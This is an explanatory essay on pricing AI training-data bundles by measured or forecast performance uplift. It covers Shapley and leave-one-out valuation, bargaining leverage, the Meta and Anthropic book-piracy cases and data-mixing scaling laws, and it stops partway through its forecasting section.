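# Pricing training-data bundles by predicted performance uplift: bidding, marginal contribution and revenue sharing

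## How training data is priced now and what pricing by uplift means

Training data is the text, images, recordings, medical records or other material that a machine-learning model learns from. Developers train the largest language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on trillions of words, most of which they collected from the open web without paying anyone. Since about 2023 they have also been buying data, mainly from news publishers, stock-photo libraries, academic presses and discussion sites.

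Buyers and sellers usually negotiate the price in private. The price depends on more than how much the data improves the model. Other factors include whether the seller could plausibly sue, whether the developer could get similar material elsewhere, and how big each party is. A small publisher and a large one with equally useful archives can receive very different amounts.

Another way to set the price is to measure or forecast how much the data improves a model, and charge accordingly. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, suggest that the improvement predicted from the data "could inform its market value", in place of bargaining power. Theirs is a position paper, and they didn't build a marketplace to test the idea, but other researchers have worked on most of its parts separately, some for years.

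### Loss, uplift and bundles

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Loss scores these predictions, and lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text the developer kept out of training. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.00 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 13.5% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 1.88 means about 15.3%.

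Uplift is how much a model's loss falls, or its accuracy rises, when the developer adds data to what it already has. Data is normally sold in bundles. A bundle is a collection sold as one item, such as a newspaper's archive or a catalogue of songs.

A bundle's uplift depends mostly on what it is added to. Suppose a developer has a model with a loss of 2.00 and can add bundle A, bundle B or both. Each 0.01 reduction in loss is worth $1m to the developer.

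| Data used | Loss | Uplift | Worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data only | 2.00 | none | none |
| Existing data + A | 1.90 | 0.10 | $10m |
| Existing data + B | 1.92 | 0.08 | $8m |
| Existing data + A + B | 1.88 | 0.12 | $12m |

The separate uplifts add up to 0.18, but the two bundles together bring only 0.12 because A and B overlap. For example, both might be news archives covering the same decade. A's worth therefore depends on what the developer already holds. A's marginal contribution, the change in performance when A joins a given set of other data, is 0.10 if the developer has not bought B and 0.04 if it has.

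There are two standard ways to reduce this to one number per bundle. The first, leave-one-out value, is performance with everything minus performance with one bundle removed. Removing A raises the loss from 1.88 to 1.92, so A's leave-one-out value is 0.04. Removing B instead raises it to 1.90, so B's is 0.02. These sum to 0.06, half of the uplift from the pair. A developer that paid each owner the leave-one-out value would pay $6m for $12m of improvement. If B were an exact copy of A, both leave-one-out values could be zero, however useful the content.

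The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings, deals with this by averaging each bundle's marginal contribution over every order in which the bundles could arrive. A contributes 0.10 when it comes first and 0.04 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.07. B contributes 0.08 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.05. Shapley values always add up to the bundles' combined uplift, here 0.12, however much the bundles overlap. At $1m per 0.01, A's owner would get $7m and B's owner $5m.

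Calculating Shapley values exactly means measuring performance for every combination of bundles. Two bundles need four measurements, one for each row of the table, and twenty need more than a million. In the literal version, each measurement is a training run, so anyone who wants to use Shapley values on a large model has to estimate them with less computation.

The result also depends heavily on the figure of $1m per 0.01, which was chosen to make the sums easy. A real developer would need to know how a change in loss affects revenue, and the relation may not be linear. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, point out that machine-learning research reports what data contributes in technical units, which nobody has translated into prices. Records of which datasets each firm used, how its models performed and what they earned would allow a translation, but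 they are not public.

### Why data is awkward to sell

Data would be strange to price even if uplift could be measured perfectly. The cost of producing most goods sets a floor on their price, but another copy of a dataset costs almost nothing to make. Data is also nonrival, meaning that one developer's use leaves just as much for the next. A seller can therefore sell the same archive many times, and any price above zero is better than no sale, provided the sale doesn't undermine another.

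Data is nonrival in the sense that copying it leaves the original intact, but its commercial value is somewhat rival. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that exclusive access commands a premium and that data loses value as more buyers get it. Datasets also go stale, and test questions that leak into training sets stop being useful as tests.

Overlap between bundles hurts sellers more than the two-bundle example might suggest. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) models many creators who each produce a noisy signal of the best answer to a user's question, with correlated errors. A single AI firm sets the price, buys the signals and combines them. Because the signals are similar, each creator who sells also gives away part of what the others have to sell, so the firm has little reason to pay anyone much. In the model, the price falls as the correlation rises, and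 the quality of the combined output is exactly half of what would be best for society, even with strong property rights and costless bargaining. The exact half is tentative, because it comes from an early draft that assumes one buyer dictating prices to creators who accept them. The direction seems right, though, and the table above gives the intuition, with A losing 60% of its value once the developer has B.

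Buyers also have trouble inspecting data before they pay for it. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers do not know what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A developer that has examined a full dataset closely enough to judge it may have a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox and connect it to George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for used cars. If buyers can't tell good data from bad, they will offer an average price, and the owners of good data will stay away. Arrow's problem worsens Akerlof's, because sellers who fear giving their data away refuse inspection, which leaves buyers guessing about quality.

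This is an immediate practical obstacle to pricing by uplift, because somebody has to run the data through a model before the sale to learn what it adds. Jia and colleagues propose a "sandbox" that trains small models on samples of the candidate bundles and extrapolates the results to full size. This reduces what the seller has to reveal, but it also makes the price depend on a forecast.

A buyer can read every document in a bundle and still not know whether the seller had the right to license it or whether the people who appear in it consented.

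### What buyers pay now

Most public knowledge of training-data prices comes from press reports, company announcements and filings. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas went through deals from 2020 to 2025 and sorted their pricing into five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What the buyer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-unit pricing | Each track, image, title or minute | €0.30–€2 for an independent music track; $1–4 for a minute of video |
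| Aggregate licensing | Time-limited access to a whole archive or feed | Google's contract with Reddit, about $60m a year |
| Service-based pricing | Labelling, cleaning or checking existing data | Annotation work through Scale AI |
| Commissioning | New data made to order | Mercor, which hires experts to write training material and had revenue of about $450m a year |
| Open commons | Nothing | Common Crawl's web archive; the Protein Data Bank |

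Open commons belongs in a list of pricing mechanisms, even though the data is free, because free data limits what anyone can charge for a close substitute. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also describe implicit exchange, where users of a free service give up rights over what they post and the platform sells the posts. Their example is Reddit's deal with Google, which is an implicit exchange for the people who wrote the posts but falls into another category for the buyer.

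None of the mechanisms ties the price to a measured change in a model. Per-unit prices come closest to a standard price list, but a minute of video costs the same whether it adds something new or repeats the previous thousand minutes. Books also have per-title prices, and there is enough evidence about both their prices and their effect on models to discuss them separately. Large deals usually use aggregate licensing, a fixed fee for a bundle.

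Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly known deals. The price is undisclosed in 57 of them, and the other 16 total $677.3m, counting the low end wherever reports give a range. News Corp's five-year contract with OpenAI accounts for $250m of that total, while Reddit's contract with Google is counted for a single year, at $60m. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of the 73. Only six entries mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and four are disputes in litigation, such as *The New York Times* against OpenAI, rather than agreed deals. Jia and colleagues warn that their list leans towards large, English-language and American agreements, and that it must miss many private ones.

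The two surveys sometimes report different values for the same contract. For Tempus, a health-data company, Jia and colleagues record $72.8m, while Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record $200m over three years. The figures may differ because they cover different periods. Still, if careful people working from public sources can differ this much, a seller will have trouble finding the going rate.

The best-known price is in the deal that News Corp, owner of *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London, signed with OpenAI in May 2024. The *Journal* reported that it was worth more than $250m over five years, including credit for OpenAI's services. Quartz describes it as the largest disclosed agreement of its kind. At about $50m a year, it is well above *The New York Times*'s deal with Amazon ($20m to $25m a year) and the *Financial Times*'s with OpenAI (a reported $5m to $10m a year).

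Those figures can't be read as a ranking of how much each archive helps a model, because a contract may also pay for other uses. In *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), OpenAI said the contract let it display News Corp's journalism in answers to users' questions and "enhance its products". Displaying journalism in answers is grounding, where a system looks up a document while answering, and it is a separate service from training. The contract has one price for both, so nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the $50m a year pays for uplift.

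Exclusivity makes prices even harder to interpret. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's OpenAI contract as exclusive and suggest that this raised the price. But News Corp has since signed with Meta for up to $50m a year, as Tobitt reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), so the exclusivity was either narrow or nonexistent. The second contract does illustrate nonrivalry, because News Corp sold much the same journalism again for about the same money.

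Reddit's 2024 share-offering documents put the total value of its data contracts at $203m, over terms of two to three years. By July 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, was telling investors that the data had become more essential since the first contracts. Quartz describes talks with Google and OpenAI about "dynamic pricing", under which Reddit would earn more as its posts became more valuable to AI answers. That would be a step towards paying for contribution, though to answers rather than to training. A year later, *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (International Business Times, 2026) relayed reports that Reddit might let the Google contract lapse because Google's AI summaries were reducing the number of visitors to its site.

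The market has been moving away from selling data mainly for training. Rob Kelly, who runs the media show Media & the Machine, keeps a list of 99 licensing deals. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly estimates that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50% of deals, with grounding catching up. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. Even so, a price based on training uplift would now cover only part of what publishers sell.

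### The same uplift at two prices

If one seller owns both bundles A and B, the developer would pay at most $12m for them, which is what they are worth to it together. But we can infer very little from that maximum about the price the developer will actually pay.

The price also depends on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Under the standard benchmark in bargaining theory, which goes back to John Nash's 1950 work, each side in a case like this one receives the value of its outside option, and they split evenly whatever the deal adds.

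Suppose first that the developer can get the data without a licence, for instance by scraping it from the web, and expects to pay $3m in damages, for example because there is a 25% chance of a $12m judgment. Without a deal, the developer ends up with $12m − $3m = $9m and the seller with $3m. The total is $12m, the same as with a deal. Ignoring legal costs, the deal adds nothing, and the price is $3m.

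Now suppose the developer cannot use the data without the seller's agreement, because the archive is behind a login or a court would order the developer to stop using it. Without a deal both sides get nothing, so the deal adds the whole $12m, and an even split gives a price of $6m.

The uplift is 0.12 in both cases, and a better measurement of it would change neither price. The price doubled because the developer lost its alternative.

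If the developer's chance of losing in court halves, the first price falls to $1.5m. If the two sides' legal costs differ, the price shifts by half the difference, in favour of the side with lower costs. If going to court would cost the seller more than the $3m it expects to win, it has no credible threat to sue, so the developer takes the data for nothing. This probably explains much of why individual creators receive so little. Of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven pay the people who made the material. Kelly describes similar pressure on mid-sized publishers, which lack the lawyers of the big ones.

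Ownership also affects the price. If A and B in the second case have different owners, and the developer bargains with each as though the other had already signed, it splits $4m with A's owner and $2m with B's owner. The developer then pays $3m in total, compared with $6m when one seller held both. This discount comes from the overlap problem in the model by Farboodi and colleagues, and it is the usual argument for letting creators license collectively.

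The seller's costs can raise the price. If signing would cost the seller $4m in lost visitors, the even-split price in the second case rises from $6m to $8m. Reddit's second thoughts about Google look like an example of this, although it isn't clear how much of its lost traffic Reddit would win back by refusing.

Real sellers seem to understand this. In *News Corp CEO Warns of 'Slimy Sea of AI Slop'* (2026), Katz reported that News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, threatened more lawsuits while hinting at more licensing deals. The threat and the hint are part of the same bargaining position. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* sued OpenAI and then settled by signing a commercial agreement with it. Reddit planned to start testing a version of its site in late 2026 that only logged-in users can read, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it, according to Vargas (2026) in *Reddit Is Going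 Login Only. Blame Google*. A login wall doesn't improve the posts, but if it works, it moves Reddit from the first case towards the second.

The courts have not settled which case applies, which makes "expected damages" hard for a developer to estimate. Farboodi and colleagues compare two American rulings from 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on copyrighted books was fair use, meaning lawful without permission, where Anthropic had bought the books, but not where it had downloaded them from pirate sites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, on similar facts, a different judge ruled for Meta even though its copies came from pirate sites, but added that a better factual record might have reversed the outcome.

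### Three designs, and what they would have to change

Jia and colleagues sketch three ways to base prices on uplift. In the first, developers bid for access to a bundle according to the accuracy improvement they expect or receive. In the second, the price depends on the bundle's marginal contribution to the model's performance. In the third, data owners receive a share of the finished model's revenue, divided according to how much each owner's data contributed. Some publishers and songwriters already receive money under schemes presented as paying by contribution.

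Each design depends on a measurement that somebody has a reason to distort. Jia and colleagues list this "gaming" among their open problems, since contributors will optimize for a metric once their pay depends on it. Even with a perfect measurement, the developer must first agree to the scheme, as the bargaining example shows. A developer that can use the data unlicensed at an expected cost of $3m will reject any formula that sets the price at $7m, however accurate. One with no other access might accept anything up to $12m, and the dispute would then be over which formula to use. Leave-one-out values would give the sellers $6m in total and Shapley values $12m, and both are defensible readings of "pay for what the data adds".

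So in each case, the question is whether measuring uplift stops bargaining power from affecting the price or only fixes the sum that the two sides bargain over.

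## What one book adds to a model, and what developers paid for books

Books are probably where measured uplift and price differ most. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled two days apart on lawsuits by authors whose books Meta and Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. Both companies had used Library Genesis (LibGen), which offers millions of books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta argued that any one book changes a model too little to matter, and it won. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic won on part of the case and then agreed to pay about $3,000 a title to settle the rest.

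### Meta's test of a single book

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Meta did not dispute the copying but argued that it was fair use, a defence that depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. The authors mainly argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, and Meta replied that there were no such fees to lose.

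One of Meta's expert witnesses said that adding a single book to the pretraining data changed a model's scores on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, and called this "a meaningless change no different from noise". This change is in effect the book's leave-one-out value. The computer scientist Vincent discussed the figure in April 2025, after *Vanity Fair* had reported it.

The figure spread without the details needed to interpret it. Citing the machine-learning researcher Lucas Beyer, Vincent lists these as the size of the model, the length of training, the exact benchmarks and how much scores vary between runs of the same experiment. The variation matters most here. BoolQ, a benchmark that Meta used in other tests of book data, has 15,942 yes/no questions, so 0.06% is fewer than ten of them. If a model gets about 80% right, the random choice of test questions gives its score a standard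 error of about 0.32 percentage points, about five times the effect. Reducing the error to 0.03 points would take about 1.8 million questions. "No different from noise" therefore means that nobody could detect one book's effect with tests like these. The effect could still be positive, and the effects of millions of books can add up to a large one.

In its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta argued that a book's contribution to a model is "infinitesimally small", citing a declaration by its expert Lyle Ungar. Meta also said that authors, not publishers, usually hold the right to license a book for training, so a developer would have to negotiate hundreds of thousands of contracts, perhaps millions. Because each contract would cost more than the book is worth to the developer, Meta argued, no market could form. It said its own talks with publishers in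 2022 and early 2023 had failed because the publishers lacked the rights, had too few titles or wanted too much money.

The same lawyers said that news publishers and Reddit were different because each owns a large archive and can license it in one negotiation. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on how many pages one seller can license and has little to do with how much a page of news improves a model compared with a page of a novel.

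### What the judge made of it

Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), which also granted Meta's motion on training. He held that it did not matter whether a market for licensing books as training data existed. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee for that use, so if courts counted the lost fee as market harm, owners would win that part of every fair use case. Authors have no legal claim to fees for a use that is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose, and Chhabria found training a language model highly transformative.

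Meta won because the plaintiffs offered almost no evidence for the argument Chhabria thought strongest, that AI-written books would flood the market and take sales from human authors. The 0.06% figure did not decide the case. The ruling binds only the thirteen plaintiffs, and it left open a separate claim that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them.

Chhabria mostly agreed with the authors about the value of books as a group. He found that books make especially valuable training data because they are long, consistent and well written, which helps a model work with long stretches of text. One Meta employee had called books the "best resources we can think of", and Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100m on licences. Chhabria found it "hard to believe" that a licensing market could not develop. He reasoned that even if one book is worth too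 little to justify a negotiation, developers would presumably want to license many at once, and publishers would start collecting the necessary rights from their authors.

He also cited Ungar's declaration, which Meta's lawyers had used, for the point that models improve with more text. A model trained only on public-domain books would therefore presumably perform much worse than one also trained on copyrighted books. Ungar's evidence supports both sides because removing one book can have no measurable effect even if removing all of them has a large one.

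The record also contains something close to the pre-sale test that pricing by uplift needs. Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to test whether its books were worth training on, and planned to license them if they were. In spring 2023, with no licences signed, it decided to train on the downloaded copies. It then checked the publishers' catalogues against the pirated files, found most of the titles already there, and stopped negotiating. This is the verification paradox from the previous section, since Meta had inspected the books in full and no longer needed to pay for them.

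Meta may have had another reason to stop. Publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta in 2026, and their complaint quotes an employee as saying that licensing even a single book would prevent the company from leaning "into the fair use strategy" (Michigan Public, 2026). If the quotation is fair, the first licence might have weakened Meta's defence for every other book. That risk would have far outweighed the licence fee, and no uplift measurement would have made the deal attractive.

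### What Anthropic paid for

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz* that Anthropic could train on lawfully acquired books but not keep pirated copies. Anthropic therefore faced trial only over the pirated copies, and it settled for $1.5bn. According to AI Law Wiki, the settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, and Anthropic will pay more if the list of works grows.

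The amount makes sense as a price for legal risk. American law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 500,000 works, the minimum is $375m and the maximum is $75bn. Anthropic paid four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum, which is roughly what a company might pay if it expected to lose, but not catastrophically.

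The settlement pays the same amount for each qualifying title, regardless of uplift. A long history counts the same as a short romance, and a book that Anthropic downloaded but never trained on counts as much as one it used in every model. Anthropic also bought and scanned large numbers of printed books, which presumably taught its models just as much, but their authors get nothing from the settlement. To qualify, a title needed a standard book number and a timely copyright registration. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, and about half a million works remained after the lawyers removed duplicates and titles that failed those conditions. The settlement ends claims only over what Anthropic had already done and gives it no licence for future training.

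Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the *Bartz v Anthropic* settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). Some of the objecting authors thought the sum too small (CADE, *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors*). Several appeals followed (Writer Beware, 2026, *Anthropic Settlement Update*). Anthropic was to pay in four instalments, the last due in September 2027.

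Other prices can be compared with the $3,000. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors $2,500 a title for a three-year training licence, half of the $5,000 that the developer, reportedly Microsoft, would pay. HarperCollins offered the same amount for every title, regardless of how much the title might add to a model. If Meta had spent its $100m on as many works as the Anthropic settlement covers, it would have paid $200 each.

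The lowest price a developer can pay for a book is that of a used copy. Meta's lawyers pointed out that the company could have bought second-hand copies, or scanned books in partnership with libraries, and paid the authors nothing either way. If Alsup's reasoning holds on appeal in other cases, every developer can buy and scan any book in print instead of licensing it, and has no need to pay an author more than that would cost. A publisher could still charge for convenience, clean digital files or books that are hard to find.

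### Experiments on groups of works

Meta had also tested books in groups. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site that summarised the internal results in the *Kadrey* documents, adding science, technology and fiction books to the training data improved Llama's score on BoolQ by 4.5%, and adding fiction alone improved it by 6%. The gain on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, was 5.5%. If the BoolQ percentages are shares of all the questions, 4.5% is about 700 more correct answers, compared with fewer than ten for a single book.

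Oddly, fiction alone did better than fiction with science and technology. The other books may have taken up training time that would have been better used on fiction, or the gap may be variation between runs. In either case, the 4.5% cannot be divided proportionally among the three kinds of book. The result was worse when science and technology books were added to fiction, but they might well have helped if they had been added first.

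*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct experiment on copyrighted material. A group in Norway that included the National Library trained seven-billion-parameter models on a base collection of text and on versions of it with publishers' books, newspapers or both added. They then tested the models on a wide range of Norwegian-language tasks. Adding books and newspapers together tended to improve performance, but adding fiction seemed to make it worse.

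This is better evidence for pricing than most, because the same people trained all the models in the same way and varied only the data. The researchers suggested that such experiments could inform a scheme for compensating authors. Under a strict version of that scheme, Norwegian novelists would get nothing or would owe money, while Meta's BoolQ result would rank novelists first for payment. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they differ in language, tests and the models' earlier training data. But someone has to choose the tests before pricing a novel, and novelists and newspapers would choose different ones. Norwegian also has much less free text than English, so a Norwegian publisher's archive has fewer substitutes and probably provides more uplift.

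In *Cloze Encounters* (2025), Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj studied Books3, a pirated collection that Meta and others used. They gave existing models short passages from 12,916 books, some in Books3 and some not, and asked them to fill in a character's name that had been blanked out. Comparing the two groups directly could mislead, because pirated books may also be discussed more online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the fact that Books3 contains a larger share of the books from some years than from others, which has little to do with how well known any one book is.

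Being in Books3 raised the score by about 21–23% for OpenAI's GPT models and by about 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The study found no effect for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The gains were larger for less popular books, which have fewer reviews and summaries elsewhere for a model to learn from.

The law professor Matthew Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that this test measures memory and reveals almost nothing about performance. Filling in a name from a particular novel depends on having seen that novel, and a model could do it well and still be poor at translating, drafting or summarising. He adds that other researchers had already used the same test specifically to detect memorisation. Sag is right that the 21% figure doesn't measure how much GPT improved as a product, and a developer negotiating with an author would make the same point.

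The result is still useful for pricing, because a single book's effect shows up when the test is about that book. The commercial value of that effect depends on what users ask. Someone who wants to discuss a little-known novel with a chatbot benefits from a model trained on it. But a developer could serve that user by grounding, which would be a different sale, and a model that memorizes too much of a book creates a legal risk. Meta trained Llama to avoid reproducing passages, and neither side's expert could get more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books out of it.

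*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what the whole stock of unlicensed text is worth to a developer, because it reports on models trained without it. The researchers collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including old books, scientific papers and code. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. Both were competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which used similar amounts of computing and were trained on unlicensed text, including Books3.

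This counts against Chhabria's presumption that a model without copyrighted books would lag significantly, at least for small models. If free text alone gets a developer to the same score, the uplift from everything else is close to zero, and so is the most the developer should pay for it. But the comparison isn't controlled. Meta trained its models about two years earlier, and the Common Pile researchers had better data-filtering methods, which may have hidden a real loss from leaving out the books.

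Scale is a bigger problem. Eight terabytes of text is around two trillion tokens, at about four bytes a token. According to Meta's internal documents, an advanced model would need "tens of trillions of high quality tokens". A developer building a small model can probably manage with free text, but one building a large model would run out and have to repeat it, so the same archive is worth more to the second developer.

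### Why the unit of sale decides the price

Suppose a collection has 1,000 books on 100 topics, ten to a topic. The first book a developer trains on in each topic lowers the loss by 0.001, and the other nine add nothing, so the whole collection lowers the loss by 0.1. At the earlier rate of $1m for each 0.01, it is worth $10m.

| What the developer has to do without | Rise in loss | Most it would pay to avoid this |
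|---|---|---|
| One book | 0 | $0 |
| 500 books chosen at random | about 0.0001 | about $10,000 |
| All ten books on one topic | 0.001 | $100,000 |
| 900 books chosen at random | about 0.035 | about $3.5m |
| All 1,000 books | 0.1 | $10m |

If 1,000 authors each sell one book and the developer pays each author the book's leave-one-out value, the developer pays nothing for $10m of improvement. One organisation selling all the same books for the same model could ask for up to $10m.

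Even a publisher with a random half of the books can charge almost nothing, because there is nearly always another book on the same topic. Ten books that together exhaust a topic are worth ten times as much as 500 that don't. To collect most of the value, a seller has to control nearly all the substitutes, including the pirated ones.

Real books are not perfect substitutes, so the leave-one-out value of a book is more likely tiny than zero. Even if books did not overlap at all, each would be worth little because there are so many. If 500,000 books were worth $10m together and each contributed equally, each would be worth $20, which is less than lawyers would charge to negotiate a licence for it. Meta's argument about transaction costs is therefore correct for books sold one at a time, but not for books sold through an organisation that already holds the rights. Chhabria noted that authors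 have no such organisation for AI training.

A developer that agreed to pay by Shapley value would pay $10,000 for each of the 1,000 books, and so the full $10m, whether it bought them singly or as a bundle. But a developer that can buy the books one at a time for nothing has no reason to agree.

### Which group to measure

Vincent objects that the 0.06% figure assumes every author bargains alone. If all the world's data creators acted together, they could be credited with 100% of the model's performance. He considers both cases unrealistic and would measure the contributions of firms, groups of firms or whole sectors instead. He argues that no technical method can determine the right group size, because it depends on how well the creators can coordinate.

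Developers can reasonably complain that this lets sellers choose the answer, because almost any kind of text becomes indispensable if the group is wide enough. The value in the last row of the table also exists only if the sellers act together. Economists would normally call that a cartel, and a coalition of authors that jointly refused to sell might have trouble with competition law. Developers can also point to the Common Pile. The loss from doing without books as a group depends on how much other good text exists, and that amount keeps growing.

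Authors can reasonably reply that the one-book test also relies on an assumption, because it measures what a book adds to a model that already has all the others. Meta could run the test that way because it had downloaded the others without paying for them. If Meta had started with no books and bought them in sequence, the early ones would have been worth a good deal and only the late ones almost nothing. The test values every author's book as if it were the last one added, which can't be right because only one book can be last.

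The test also doesn't show what a fair total would be. Meta expected between $460bn and $1.4tn of revenue from generative AI over ten years. Anthropic's $1.5bn is about 0.3% of the lower figure, so a company expecting that much revenue would bring in another $1.5bn, before costs, if a book collection raised its revenue by about 0.3%. Nobody has published the records needed to tell whether a 5% gain on a reading test would raise revenue that much.

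## Forecasting what a bundle will add before buying it

A developer and a seller who fix a price before training need a forecast of the uplift. The developer could measure the uplift by training its full-size model with and without the bundle, but the result would come too late to set the price. It can make a forecast with less compute by training small models or using the gradients of an existing model.

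### Proxy runs and a fitted curve

A proxy run trains a small model on a sample of the data. One run reveals little, so researchers train many small models on different mixtures and fit a curve to the losses. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed this curve:

loss = b + k · exp(t₁w₁ + t₂w₂ + … + tₙwₙ)

Here w₁ is the share of the training tokens that comes from source 1, and the shares add up to 1. The constant b is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k sets the size of the part that can change. Each t measures how much a source changes the loss, with a negative t lowering it and a positive t raising it. Researchers choose the values of b, k and the t's that best reproduce the losses they measured.

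Each kind of test text needs its own curve, because a source can help with one kind and hurt with another. Ye and colleagues found that training on dialogue helped models predict web text, and that training on code and mathematics made them worse at predicting prose. Most pairs of sources hardly affected each other. To get the overall loss, the developer averages the curves, weighting each by how much it cares about that kind of text.

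Suppose a developer has only web text, is considering buying a news archive, and cares equally about performance on web text and news. It trains small models on three mixtures and extrapolates their losses to the size of model it plans to build, which gives the first three rows of the table.

| News share of tokens | Loss on web text | Loss on news | Average | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
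| 0% | 1.900 | 2.100 | 2.000 | Small runs, scaled up |
| 10% | 1.910 | 2.000 | 1.955 | Small runs, scaled up |
| 20% | 1.922 | 1.950 | 1.936 | Small runs, scaled up |
| 30% | 1.936 | 1.925 | 1.931 | Fitted curve |
| 40% | 1.954 | 1.913 | 1.933 | Fitted curve |

The first 10 percentage points of news lower the loss on news by 0.100, and the next 10 lower it by 0.050. If the reduction keeps halving, the loss can fall by 0.200 in total, so b is 1.90, k is 0.20 and t is about −6.9. On web text, each 10-point step raises the loss by 1.2 times as much as the one before, which gives b = 1.85, k = 0.05 and t of about 1.8. Each loss needs only one t because, with two sources, the news share determines the web share. The average loss is lowest when news makes up about 31% of the tokens. The forecast uplift is 0.069, or $6.9m at the earlier rate of $1m for each 0.01.

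Small errors in the loss change the archive's value a lot. If the loss on news at a 20% share had been 1.96 instead of 1.95, half a percent higher, the forecast uplift would be about 0.060 and the archive would be worth $0.9m less.

The curve fitted well in Ye and colleagues' own test. They trained models on 32 mixtures of code, web pages and Books3, the pirated book collection from the previous section. They then fitted the curve to the results from 24 mixtures and used it to predict the other eight. The average error was 0.007 on books, 0.008 on web pages and 0.037 on code.

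Forecasting the loss of a larger model takes two more steps. Ye and colleagues trained models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, for 30 billion tokens each. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss from 30 billion tokens to 100 billion, then used the four sizes to extrapolate it to a model with a billion parameters. They then fitted the mixing law and looked for the best shares. The billion-parameter model they trained on those shares did as well as the standard mixture would have done with an estimated 48% more training steps.

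Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. By that measure, the 80 small runs took nearly six times as much compute as the single run they were used to forecast. They would take only about 0.06% of the compute of a run with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, but the developer would then be extrapolating more than a hundredfold in both model size and data. *Chameleon* (2025) describes a method that needs just one proxy model and about a hundredth of the compute.

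### How accurate the curves are

In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), Shukor, Bethune and colleagues tested a different formula on larger models. They fitted it to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of 3- and 7-billion-parameter models trained on mixtures not used in the fit. The average error ranged from 0.3% on C4, a collection of web pages, to 4.5% on Wikipedia.

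These are good forecasts of loss, but pricing a bundle requires a forecast of uplift. A 1% error in a loss of 2.00 is 0.02, or $2m, and the whole news archive above was worth $6.9m. Some of the error should cancel, since the developer uses the same curve to forecast the loss with and without the bundle. It is hard to tell how much, because researchers normally report only the error in the loss itself.

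The exponential curve of Ye and colleagues has also done worse when other researchers tested it. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) compared several formulas on 64 models, each with a billion parameters and trained on a different random mixture of 17 sources.

| Formula | Average relative error | Average error in loss | Error at $1m per 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Ye and colleagues) | 7.0% | 0.059 | $5.9m |
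| Additive (Shukor and colleagues) | 2.2% | 0.052 | $5.2m |
| Dai and Zheng's own | 1.5% | 0.034 | $3.4m |

This was the easy version of the problem because the models used for fitting and testing were the same size. The number of sources probably made the exponential formula less accurate. With 17 sources, it has 19 constants to estimate for each kind of test text from fewer than 64 runs, while Dai and Zheng's formula has five.

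Dai and Zheng need so few because they start from a theory of why mixtures matter. They assume that every source teaches the same basic skills, plus specialised skills of its own. A model has room for a limited number of skills, so giving one source a larger share crowds out the specialised skills of the others. A source's loss also depends on how many of its tokens the model has seen, and some sources need more tokens than others. A larger model has more room, so the best mixture changes with model size. Dai and Zheng fitted their formula to models of 200 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a model of 700 million. That mixture beat the best mixture for the smaller size.

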